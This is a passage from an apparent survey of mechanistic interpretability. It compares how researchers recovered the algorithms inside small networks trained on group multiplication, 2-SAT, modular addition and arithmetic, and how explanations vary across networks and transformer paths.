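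In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained MLPs with one hidden layer on this task and proposed that the networks multiply matrices. Representation theory shows how to assign a matrix ρ(a) to each shuffle a so that combining shuffles corresponds to multiplying their matrices. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the shuffle that undoes c. The trace is largest when c is the right answer. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

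The evidence looked strong because traces from just two sets of matrices explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest of the scores reduced the loss by 70 per cent.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained the same kind of network on the same task and came to a different conclusion. In their account, a neuron checks a fact such as whether the two shuffles together move the card in place 1 to place 5. The first shuffle moves that card to a middle place, and the second moves a card from a middle place to place 5. The neuron gives each middle place a different number, for example 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, and subtracts the second shuffle's number from the first's. The result is zero only if the two middle places are the same, in which case the card ends up in place 5. There are 25 such facts, one for each pair of starting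 and final places, and together they identify the shuffle. The shuffles that share one of these facts form a coset.

Stander and colleagues tested several predictions of this account on 128 networks. Reversing the sign of the numbers from one shuffle should stop them cancelling, and when the researchers did this, accuracy fell to zero. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent when they reversed the signs for both shuffles, as predicted. The neurons also set negative totals to zero, which loses information, so a function that makes negative totals positive should work better. Substituting that function lowered the loss, a result that did not follow from the matrix account.

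They found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case with one-by-one matrices. They also proved that counting the cosets shared by the true product and a candidate answer gives scores that correlate with the traces. The main evidence for the matrix account therefore fit their own account equally well.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the accounts by Chughtai and colleagues and by Stander and colleagues both describe individual neurons correctly but leave out how the neurons work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how the neurons multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues did not explain why the network uses one set of cancelling numbers rather than another, even though a poor set would leave many other totals close to zero.

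Both earlier descriptions left out a set of points that the matrices only rearrange. The main set of matrices for five cards has five such points, evenly spaced in four-dimensional space, and each shuffle's matrix rearranges them just as the shuffle rearranges the cards. Neurons built from these points fit both descriptions. A complete circuit needs a neuron for each ordered pair of points, 25 in all. This also explains why networks in the first study learned one set of four-by-four matrices much more often than another. The less common set needs at least ten points, and so at least 100 neurons.

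Wu and colleagues then turned the explanations into compact proofs for 100 networks trained on the shuffling task, using the method that Gross and colleagues had applied to networks that find the largest number. The proofs based on the coset account guaranteed no accuracy above 0 per cent for any network. Those based on the new account guaranteed at least 95 per cent for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time that brute force took. They guaranteed nothing for roughly half, and inspection showed that many of these networks departed from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of points.

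All the networks, including those that nobody could fully explain, fitted both earlier descriptions. A description can therefore be accurate for nearly every neuron and still fall well short of explaining the network. Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander's interventions on a network that could not have been using cosets, and the results supported the same conclusion, so passing those tests was weaker evidence than it had seemed. A guarantee of zero does not prove an account wrong, since a better proof might derive a higher guarantee from the same idea.

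### Checking logical formulas

The best-explained tasks include some that do not involve groups, such as 2-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. A formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)" is a list of clauses with two terms each, and every clause must hold. Palumbo and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables, and it judged 99.76 per cent of test formulas correctly.

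The recovered algorithm has two stages:

1. The first layer reads the clauses. At the second term of each clause, the attention head looks mostly at that term and the one before it, and the layer stores the pair there.
2. The second layer tries out assignments. Five variables allow only 32 combinations of true and false, and 34 of the 512 neurons respond to formulas that particular combinations satisfy. If any of these neurons is strongly active, the network answers "satisfiable".

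Trying every combination works here because the problem is small, though computer scientists have much faster methods for solving 2-SAT. With 20 variables there would be over a million combinations, so a network of this size would have to use another method, which might be harder to read.

The two-stage summary also simplifies what the neurons do. In the simplest description, each neuron responds when any combination on its own list satisfies the formula. This description mispredicted which of the 34 neurons were active for up to 31 per cent of formulas. A more complicated description, which allowed some combinations to suppress a neuron, reduced that to 18 per cent. When the researchers replaced the real neurons with the simple description, the network's answer changed for up to 13.5 per cent of formulas. Setting the active neurons to a higher value than the description called for reduced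 that to under 0.3 per cent, so a test of final answers alone would have missed most of the disagreement between the description and the neurons.

### Arithmetic in language models

Language models learn arithmetic alongside everything else in their training text. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four models, including Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B they found a circuit with a faithfulness of 96 per cent. A few attention heads bring the two numbers and the operator to the final position, where the MLPs in the second half of the model produce the answer.

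Within those MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer were enough for the model to answer correctly. Most implemented a heuristic, or rule of thumb. For example, one neuron is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even, or when it falls in a certain range. Many of these rules slightly raise the score of 158, and together they make it the highest, though no single rule picks it out.

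The team sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types of heuristic. Ablating all the neurons of one type reduced accuracy on the prompts that the type should affect by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95 per cent, and had less effect on other prompts. The model may still have answered most of the affected prompts correctly because several types contribute to every answer. It made mistakes because the relevant heuristics promoted the right answer less strongly, even though wrong answers had slightly more of these heuristics.

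This explanation is less complete than the one for modular addition. It describes the parts and their general effect, but gives no short formula that predicts the model's answer to a new sum. Nearly half the important neurons for each operation mattered only for that operation, so addition, subtraction, multiplication and division each need their own list. The researchers chose the types of heuristic after looking at the neurons, and a neuron needed only a 60 per cent overlap with a type to be counted as that type. They caution that models which read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

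*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), a later paper, finds more order. It argues that three language models store numbers along a helix, a curve that circles around while moving forward, and add them with a version of the Clock algorithm. In some layers, a helix for a + b with nine adjustable numbers matched the model's internal state better than a general-purpose summary with 27 dimensions. In the main model, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build this helix, and later MLPs convert it into an answer.

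The two accounts may be compatible. A neuron that responds to even numbers is detecting a wave that repeats every two numbers, so a collection of such neurons could be a helix, with each neuron showing one part of it. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are part of the mechanism but think it includes more. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reviews both lines of work and concludes that a unified understanding of arithmetic in language models "remains open".

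### What do the readable tasks have in common?

The tasks differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate a cause, but the explanation with the most direct support is that an algorithm is easier to read when it uses mathematics people already know. Such mathematics let researchers understand the multiplication network without changing it. Fourier analysis and representation theory were both more than a century old when researchers found them in trained weights. Analysts have no comparable theory for predicting which rules of thumb a language model will learn from text.

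Symmetry makes a learned algorithm easier to check because one case can represent many. Wu and colleagues' idealised network treats every pair of shuffles alike, so they could check all 14,400 pairs by running it once. But symmetry isn't necessary, since the explanations of 2-SAT and of finding the largest number don't depend on this kind of shortcut.

The successful explanations also involve few steps and come from networks with one or two layers and a single task. A language model has to use the same weights for arithmetic, grammar and everything else, which makes it harder to tell where one mechanism ends and another begins. But even small networks with a single task can be hard to explain. The best available explanation failed for half of the 100 shuffling networks, although all 100 had the same task and architecture.

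### What memorised data leaves to recover

A network can also get its training examples right by memorising them, as the modular addition network did at first. Within about 1,400 passes through the training data, it answered nearly all the training pairs correctly but still failed on new ones. Its accuracy on new pairs rose sharply only after about 10,000 passes, a delayed jump known as grokking.

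Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to see what happened in between. At regular points in training, they removed the five key frequencies from the network's scores and measured the loss on the training pairs. At first the removal barely raised the loss, because the network was relying on memorised answers. Between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, the removal raised the loss more and more, so the network was already switching to the Clock algorithm while its accuracy on new pairs remained poor. That accuracy jumped only in the next phase, as the memorised answers faded.

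The switch depended on weight decay, a training rule that steadily shrinks all the weights. The Clock algorithm needs smaller weights than memorising the answers does, so weight decay favours it once both fit the training data. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never generalised. With enough training data, they generalised to new pairs without the delay.

An analyst who examined the network after 1,400 training passes would have found no trigonometry to recover. In the extreme case, where the answers are random, there is no rule to find. A network that memorised random answers to the same 3,800 or so training pairs would have to store about 26,000 bits, because each choice among 113 answers takes nearly seven bits. The analyst might still work out how the network stores and retrieves those answers. But no full description of the answers it stores could be much shorter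 than a list of them, and it would be easier to get that list by running the network on each pair.

Most networks learn something between a pure rule and a pure list. Nikankin and colleagues describe the heuristics they found as memorised rules, each of which covers many sums. Even the shuffling networks have to memorise something, because no formula maps input tokens to shuffles. In Chughtai and colleagues' account, the network stores a table of 120 matrices, one for each shuffle. Memorising every answer would take 14,400 entries.

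## Why do networks trained on the same task need different explanations?

Training starts from random weights and rewards only correct outputs, so two networks can learn the same task equally well with different algorithms. An analyst who has explained one may have to start again with the other. Even for a single network, several incompatible explanations can pass the same tests, leaving it unclear which one to believe.

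### The Clock and the Pizza

The Clock algorithm adds two numbers by placing them on a circle and multiplying their sines and cosines. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two one-layer transformers to add modulo 59 and found that only one used this algorithm. Both placed the numbers on circles, but one had standard attention and the other always gave every position the same attention weight.

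With constant attention, the network can only average the vectors for the two numbers, which gives the point halfway between them. On a clock face, 1 and 5 add up to 6, as do 2 and 4, and both midpoints lie between the centre and 3. The numbers 7 and 11 also give 6, but their midpoint lies on the opposite side of the centre, towards 9. All the pairs that give 6 have midpoints on the line through 3 and 9, and every other answer has its own line. The network therefore has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices, so Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm the Pizza.

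The midpoint's angle is half the angle of the sum, or points in exactly the opposite direction. MLP neurons can correct for both with absolute values, using the approximation

$$|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$$

where t is the midpoint's angle. Taking absolute values makes the two ends of a line equivalent, and 2t is the angle of the sum. At a frequency w, the two algorithms give each possible answer c these scores:

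$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor in the Pizza score is the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is zero for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. For example, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers on a clock face, but both midpoints are at the centre. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but pairs that are nearly opposite get weak scores. The network compensates by using several circles, which arrange the numbers in different orders. Its accuracy was 100 per cent when Zhong and colleagues kept six circles in its input vectors, but 32.8 per cent when they kept only one.

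The extra factor also distinguishes the algorithms. In the network with constant attention, the score for the right answer depended on a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts. When the researchers isolated one circle at a time, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the network's scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

### Which networks learn which algorithm

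Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention somewhere between constant and fully learned. Those with mostly constant attention tended to learn the Pizza and those with mostly learned attention the Clock, with a sharp change in between. Wider networks needed a larger share of learned attention to learn the Clock. Their explanation is that widening a network makes its linear layers more capable, while each attention weight is still a single number.

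This experiment kept the task fixed and varied two properties of the network, so it is close to the controlled comparison that Nanda's rule of thumb lacks. But it shows which algorithm a network learns and doesn't measure how hard that algorithm is to recover.

Some networks were intermediate between the Clock and the Pizza, possibly because they used one algorithm on some circles and the other on others. Many ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza in parallel. Most networks didn't meet the researchers' strict test for arranging numbers in circles. About 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers passed, compared with 10, 12 and 6 per cent of those with two, three and four layers. Some of the networks that failed arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues left detailed analysis of these for future work.

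### Can one description cover them all?

McCracken and colleagues argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the known solutions are versions of a single algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese remainder theorem, which breaks a problem with a large modulus into problems with smaller ones. Suppose the answer to a sum modulo 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each condition allows a set of evenly spaced numbers, called a coset, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 in both sets.

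A prime modulus such as 59 can't be divided into smaller ones, but a neuron that follows a wave still responds more strongly to some numbers than to others. These numbers are neighbours if we rearrange the circle so that the wave goes around it once. The researchers call such a group an approximate coset. Neurons with different frequencies respond to different groups, and the right answer is the number that their combined responses support most strongly. On this account, the Clock and the Pizza differ only in how their weights produce these responses.

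To test this, the team trained MLPs and transformers with one to four layers. They fitted simple waves to the first-layer neurons and could usually replace the neurons with these waves without reducing accuracy. Later layers of the transformers needed a more complicated formula, which included waves in a + b.

An analyst can use the shared description to decide what to look for in a new network, but it is general because it leaves out how the weights do the computation. An analyst who wants that detail still has to distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. McCracken and colleagues also could not explain why adding a second layer or a trainable table of input vectors makes a network use far fewer frequencies. They conjecture that approximate cosets also explain networks trained on other groups. They base this partly on Stander and colleagues' account of the shuffling networks, but Wu and colleagues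 later found that account incomplete.

### Three transformers with three circuits

Circuits can also differ between networks with the same architecture. Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, studied a task that requires several look-ups in a row. For example, if Charlie lives with Bob, Bob lives with Alice and Alice lives in Berlin, working out where Charlie lives takes three look-ups. Muşat trained three 12-layer transformers, with one attention head per layer, to output every step of the chain in an abstract version of this task. In a related experiment, transformers that had to output only the last step never learned the task.

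Muşat recovered the circuits by hand:

1. Plot each head's attention pattern for several inputs and guess which positions it needs to attend to.
2. Replace the pattern with one that attends only to those positions. If the head seems to do nothing useful, replace its pattern with uniform attention or make each position attend only to itself.
3. Keep the simplest replacement that leaves the error low, then test all the replacements together.
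4. Remove each remaining path in turn to check that the circuit needs it.

With all the replacements in place, the error stayed below 0.05, compared with less than 0.01 for the original networks. Removing another path usually raised the error to between 0.17 and 0.89, but removing the first useful head in each network raised it only to between 0.05 and 0.1.

In each transformer, only four of the 12 heads helped with the task. The first linked the two members of each pair, such as Charlie and Bob, much as the first-layer head does in an induction circuit. After that, the three circuits were very different. Three heads are enough for the task, so none of the circuits was as small as possible. In one network, a single head could have replaced the heads in layers 7 and 11.

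The networks could vary in this way because they had spare layers. There are 495 ways to choose four layers out of 12, before considering what each head does. The same procedure worked on all three networks because their attention patterns were clear enough, but Muşat had to repeat it for each one.

### What makes training runs more alike?

In the largest study of variation between runs, *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained 3,400 recurrent networks on four tasks. Recurrent networks read their input one step at a time and update an internal state at each step. The tasks were remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a wave of a given frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. They trained 50 networks in each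 condition and stopped training when the networks reached a similar error, so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison.

Researchers used three measures of variation among networks trained on the same task. To compare behaviour, they tested the networks on trials or delays twice as long as in training and calculated how much their errors differed. To compare internal activity, they fitted a matrix for each network that predicted its next state from its current one, then rotated the matrices to match as closely as possible before comparing them. To compare weights, they renumbered the neurons to make each pair of networks as similar as possible and measured the remaining distance. They then changed one factor at a time.

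| Change | Internal activity | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| More feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty favouring simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Feature learning is the extent to which training reshapes a network's internal features instead of relying on the random ones it started with. Harder tasks require more of it, which may explain why networks trained on them have more similar activity but less similar weights: fewer patterns of activity can solve a harder task, but the weights have to move further from their different starting points.

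Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which can make internal activity less alike across networks. Huang and colleagues adjusted training to keep feature learning constant, so their result for larger networks doesn't show that ordinary large networks converge on the same solution.

In a summary of the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) advise researchers looking for shared mechanisms to use larger networks, harder tasks or penalties on the weights. The first two suggestions conflict with the usual reasons for starting with toy models. A small network trained on an easy task may be the easiest to explain, but that explanation may be the least likely to apply to the next training run. However, the study compared recurrent networks without trying to explain them, so it doesn't show how much of one network's explanation applies to another with similar activity.

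Networks trained on the same task may reach different solutions, but only a few kinds. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical training settings reached qualitatively different solutions that fell into a handful of classes. *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reported several distinct strategies among 91 networks trained on one task. But standard training missed some working solutions, which *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) found by penalising new networks for resembling earlier ones.

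### Many explanations for one network

Even a single network can have more than one possible explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. The main example was an MLP with two hidden layers of three neurons each. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to specify which logic gates, such as AND and OR, the network uses and which neurons implement them.

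The researchers listed every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network removed. They then looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found 536 consistent interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

They also worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. Neurons counted as a match only if replacing their activity with their activity on another input changed the network's output in the same way as the corresponding replacement in the algorithm. Both algorithms passed, and there were 159 ways to map them onto the network.

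One circuit from a similar network shows why there are so many interpretations. One neuron is active unless both inputs are 1, and another is active only if both are 0. A later neuron that takes input from these two could be computing whether at least one is active, or just whether the first one is. Both descriptions always predict the same output, because the second neuron is never active without the first. Changing the threshold at which a neuron counts as active can also turn one gate into another.

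The total therefore includes many explanations that differ only in situations no input can produce. Others differ in more important ways, such as which algorithm they say the network uses or where they place each step.

The median number of circuit interpretations grew from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in networks with five, none of which had exactly one. Training a network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. This resembles Huang and colleagues' finding that harder tasks make internal activity more alike across networks, since a more demanding task leaves fewer possibilities in both cases.

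Choosing the smallest circuit doesn't always leave a single explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A reproduces the output, and so does one with only B. Interventions on single nodes can rule out both. If the input is 1 and a researcher sets A to 0, the full network still outputs 1 because of B, but the circuit with only A outputs 0. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the full network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B outputs 0. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the network every time, so some of the ambiguity comes from tests that are too weak.

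Language models have similar problems. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues mathematically that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found circuits with different structures that computed the same function in Pythia models of up to 1.4 billion parameters. If that is typical, it may not matter much which circuit an analyst finds. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that an analysis would report, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

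Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Having many valid explanations could even make it easier to find one. An analyst who needs to know what the network will do in situations outside the tests has more work to do, because explanations that gave the same predictions on the tests may give different ones there.

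### Algorithmic cores

One response is to look for what stays the same across networks. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, searches each network for a small set of directions in its internal activity that are both necessary and sufficient for a task. The method starts with two tables. H records the network's activity on each input, and J records how sensitive the outputs are to small changes in that activity. A standard matrix decomposition,

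$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$$

ranks directions by how much they vary between inputs and how strongly they affect the answer. The top few directions form the algorithmic core. After checking the core by ablation, Schiffman fits a matrix that describes how activity within it changes from one step to the next.

In the simplest test, three one-layer transformers learned to predict a sequence that moves between four states with fixed probabilities. Their weights had almost nothing in common, but each model had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activity. The cores pointed in almost unrelated directions, yet they held nearly the same information in different coordinates. Matrices fitted to the cores had almost the same eigenvalues as the process that generated the sequence. Eigenvalues don't depend on the choice of coordinates, so comparing them can reveal a match that comparing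 weights would miss.

The results for modular addition were less uniform. Three two-layer transformers all developed cores that rotate, as expected for numbers on a circle, but they used different sets of frequencies. When training continued with weight decay, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to 50. The number of dimensions sufficient for the task stayed about the same, so the networks were adding redundant copies. Weight decay encourages this because it penalises the sum of the squared weights. For example, one weight of 1 adds 1 to the penalty, but four weights of ¼, with the same sum, add only ¼. When Schiffman turned weight decay off after the networks had generalised, the cores stayed compact.

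Schiffman also studied six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. In each, a single direction largely controlled whether the model used a singular or plural verb, and reversing that direction produced the wrong form. Indirect object identification, the task of completing a sentence with the right name, required cores at both the repeated name and the end of the sentence. Keeping between 6 and 51 dimensions in total preserved the behaviour, but bringing it close to chance required removing 16 to 143.

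Schiffman then fitted a matrix that predicts how a change in the core at the repeated name affects the core at the end. A matrix fitted to one model and transferred to another predicted 60 per cent of the effect on average, compared with 77 per cent for a matrix fitted to the second model itself. This is good evidence that different language models share part of the computation.

This result is weaker evidence that one analysis can replace many, because Schiffman still had to extract the cores from every model and align them before transferring the matrix. The method also requires a precise question about one behaviour, and Schiffman acknowledges that there is not yet a systematic way to scale it up. A core shows which information matters and how it changes, but not which heads and neurons carry out the computation. For example, finding a rotation in a modular addition network wouldn't by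 itself distinguish the Clock from the Pizza, since both place numbers on circles.

### How much work does a shared explanation save?

Suppose that N networks use K different mechanisms. If each mechanism takes F hours to discover, and checking which one a network uses takes c hours, the average cost per network is

$$\frac{KF}{N} + c$$

If discovering a mechanism (F) takes 24 hours, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn estimated for each of Casper's challenges, and checking it takes one hour per network, explaining ten networks with the same mechanism would take an average of 3.4 hours each. The average would be 8.2 hours with three mechanisms and 25 hours if every network needed its own explanation. These figures are only illustrative, since none of the studies in this section reports how long discovery or checking took.

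The value of K depends on how detailed the explanation must be. Muşat's three transformers solved the same task with three different circuits, so finding one circuit didn't reduce the work of finding the others. A less detailed description, based on cores or approximate cosets, might cover all the networks trained on a task, and a computer can do much of the checking. Analysts who can accept a less detailed explanation therefore save the most work.

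A shared explanation can also fail when an analyst checks it. Wu and colleagues' explanation gave no guarantee for about half of the shuffling networks, so an analyst would have to examine those one by one.

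## How do extra layers and attention heads add to the work?

A network with more layers and attention heads has more parts to explain, and those parts can combine in more ways. Elhage and colleagues showed how to count the combinations in transformers without MLP layers by rewriting the network as a sum of separate paths from input to output. The number of paths grows much faster with extra layers than with extra heads in each layer, which fits Nanda's advice to keep toy models shallow. But the count is only a rough guide to the work involved, because most paths hardly matter and the count leaves out the interaction that makes induction heads possible.

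### Where a head looks and what it copies

Each attention head has four weight matrices, which produce its queries, keys, values and output. The query and key matrices only ever act together, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues therefore multiply them in pairs:

$$W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V$$

The QK part determines where the head looks. If $x_i$ is the residual stream at the current position and $x_j$ is the stream at an earlier one, the earlier position gets a score of $x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j$. A function called softmax turns the scores into the attention weights $A_{ij}$. The OV part determines what the head copies. To the stream at position i, the head adds

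$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,W_{OV}\,x_j$$

Suppose a head puts 90 per cent of its attention on C and 10 per cent on A. It writes 0.9 times the OV part's version of C plus 0.1 times its version of A. The current token affects the two percentages but not what the head copies from C or A. (Some large models share keys and values among several heads, a complication that a later section takes up.)

An analyst can record the attention weights for one input, hold them fixed and study the rest of the network separately. With those weights fixed and layer normalisation left out, an attention-only transformer just adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices.

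### From layers to paths

A one-layer transformer with h heads then computes

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,(1 + H_1 + \dots + H_h)\,W_E\,t$$

Here t stands for the tokens, $W_E$ looks up their vectors and $W_U$ converts the final stream into scores. The 1 passes the stream on unchanged, and each H is what one head adds. With h heads, multiplying out the bracket gives 1 + h terms, each a path through the network. The direct path, $W_U W_E t$, skips every head, so it can only use the current token, for example to raise the score for "Obama" after "Barack". Each of the other paths goes through one head.

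A second layer contributes a second bracket:

$$(1 + H'_1 + \dots + H'_h)(1 + H_1 + \dots + H_h)$$

This expands into one direct path, 2h paths through a single head and h² paths through a head in each layer. In general, a path can skip each layer or go through any one of its h heads, so L layers give

$$(1+h)^L$$

paths.

| Layers | Heads per layer | Total heads | Paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 24 | 25 |
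| 2 | 12 | 24 | 169 |
| 1 | 144 | 144 | 145 |
| 12 | 12 | 144 | 2.3 × 10¹³ |

Splitting 24 heads evenly between two layers gives almost seven times as many paths as putting them all in one. GPT-2 Small's 144 heads would give 145 paths in a single layer, but spread evenly across twelve layers they give about 23 trillion. Doubling the number of layers would multiply that number by 23 trillion, whereas doubling the heads in each layer would multiply it by only about 2,600.

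### Most paths contribute little

A twelve-layer transformer with 12 heads per layer has 23 trillion paths, far too many for an analyst to examine. About three quarters of them go through 11 or 12 heads, and only 9,649 go through two or fewer. If the long paths have little effect on the output, the analyst can skip nearly all of them.

Elhage and colleagues found a way to measure the combined effect of all paths of a given length without listing them:

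1. Run the model normally and save all the attention weights.
2. Run it again with those weights. Save what each head would have written, but add zeros to the stream instead. Only the direct path now reaches the output.
3. Run it a third time with the same weights. Save the heads' new outputs, but add the ones saved in the previous run. The output now includes paths through one head as well.
4. Repeat to include paths through two heads, then three, and so on.

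The fall in the loss at each step measures how much the newly included paths contribute. A path through two heads acts like an extra head with its own attention pattern. For example, two heads that each look back one token can together fetch information from two tokens back. In a two-layer model, these paths made only a small difference, and the analysis suggested that single heads in the second layer mattered most. Elhage and colleagues expect longer paths to matter more in larger models.

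Even some short paths are unimportant. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) studied a two-layer transformer that completed repeated patterns with 99.99 per cent accuracy. Cutting the direct connection from the first-layer heads to the output, while giving the second-layer heads their normal attention weights and values, lowered accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points. Earlier in training, the first-layer heads had helped the output directly, but by the end they mattered only because of what they passed to the second layer.

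### How an induction head finds its target

Holding the attention weights fixed leaves out how the network computed them. A head in a later layer can use an earlier head's output in its queries, keys or values, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. Only V-composition produces the longer paths in the count, while Q- and K-composition change how much the later head attends to each position.

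The induction head described earlier, which is the simplest kind, uses K-composition. The records that the first-layer head leaves in A B C A B become part of the second-layer head's keys:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | A | B | C | A | B |
| Recorded previous token | none | A | B | C | A |

The second-layer head's query comes from the final B and matches the record at position 3, so its OV part copies C from there.

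In terms of the matrices, the score that the second-layer head gives to position j is roughly

$$e_5^\top W_{QK}\,e_j + e_5^\top W_{QK}\,W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\,e_{j-1}$$

where $e_j$ is the vector for the token at position j and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ belongs to the first-layer head. The first term compares the final B with the token at position j. The second compares it with the token before that, and training makes this term large when the two are the same.

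In the path count, the prediction of C looks like one that a one-layer model could make, because C's vector goes through the OV part of one head and on to the output. The count leaves out the attention score, where all the computation for finding C takes place.

Extra layers and heads also add to the paths that feed into each attention score. With 12 heads in the first layer, a second-layer query can draw on 13 sources (the token itself and the 12 heads), and so can a key. Each second-layer head's score therefore has 13 × 13 = 169 terms, which is also the number of paths from input to output in the whole two-layer network. By the same calculation, the score of a head in the twelfth layer has about 3 × 10²⁴ terms.

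Many of these terms are probably negligible too. Elhage and colleagues estimated the strength of K-composition between a first-layer head and a second-layer head as

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{(2)}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}^{(1)}\rVert}$$

where the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In their original results, only K-composition with a single first-layer head stood out, and most heads seemed to work alone.

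The team later discovered that their software had rearranged the matrix product in a way that changed the answer. The corrected results showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that looks at the last several tokens. The main account of induction still held, but the team had missed some of the composition even in a two-layer model without MLPs.

Composition is also hard to see in large models. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath et al., 2026) examined attention heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model. One head often attends from a country to a place that doesn't belong with it. But in one passage, it attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase.

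The cause was an earlier head, which had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian charity and written information about Zambia into the stream at "a". The later head was responding to that information, so its behavior could not be explained from the words in the passage alone. Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced its attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08.

### What one layer cannot do

A one-layer transformer can't build the same mechanism, because its keys contain only each token and its position, not the token before it. In A B C A B, the next token should be C, since C followed the earlier B. In B A C A B, it should be A, since A followed the earlier B. C is third and the final B is fifth in both strings, so a head in a one-layer model has to give C the same score from the final B.

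*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that solves the induction heads task to solve it too. The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how much information separate parties must exchange to compute something together. A shallower network is therefore not always easier to analyse. If the task needs composition, removing a layer may leave the analyst with a much larger network or one that doesn't work.

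Extra layers can also replace extra heads. Suppose an induction head has to match the last k tokens instead of just one. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) reviews earlier work suggesting that shallow transformers need a number of heads proportional to k, while three layers with one head each are enough for any k. With k = 10, a two-layer design with ten heads in the first layer and one in the second has 22 paths, while the three-layer design has three heads and eight paths. The paper itself proves that two layers are enough for any k.

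A longer chain of steps does not always need a layer for each step. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) studies a task in which each look-up determines what to look up next. In the string b a e b c a b e b d e a, the last a before the final one is followed by b, and the last b before that one is followed by c, so the answer after two look-ups is c. The number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of look-ups, because a layer can join two chains into one twice as long. A single head may therefore be joining several steps of the algorithm, and an analyst who expects one step per layer would misread it.

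### Two heads side by side or one after the other

*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* compares very small transformers on a simplified version of indirect object identification. Each input contains two different names, then a repeat of one of them, and the model has to output the other. For example, after "John Mary John", the answer is "Mary". Six names and two possible orders give 60 sequences. The residual stream has eight dimensions, and the models have no MLPs or layer normalisation.

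| Layers | Heads per layer | Paths | Result |
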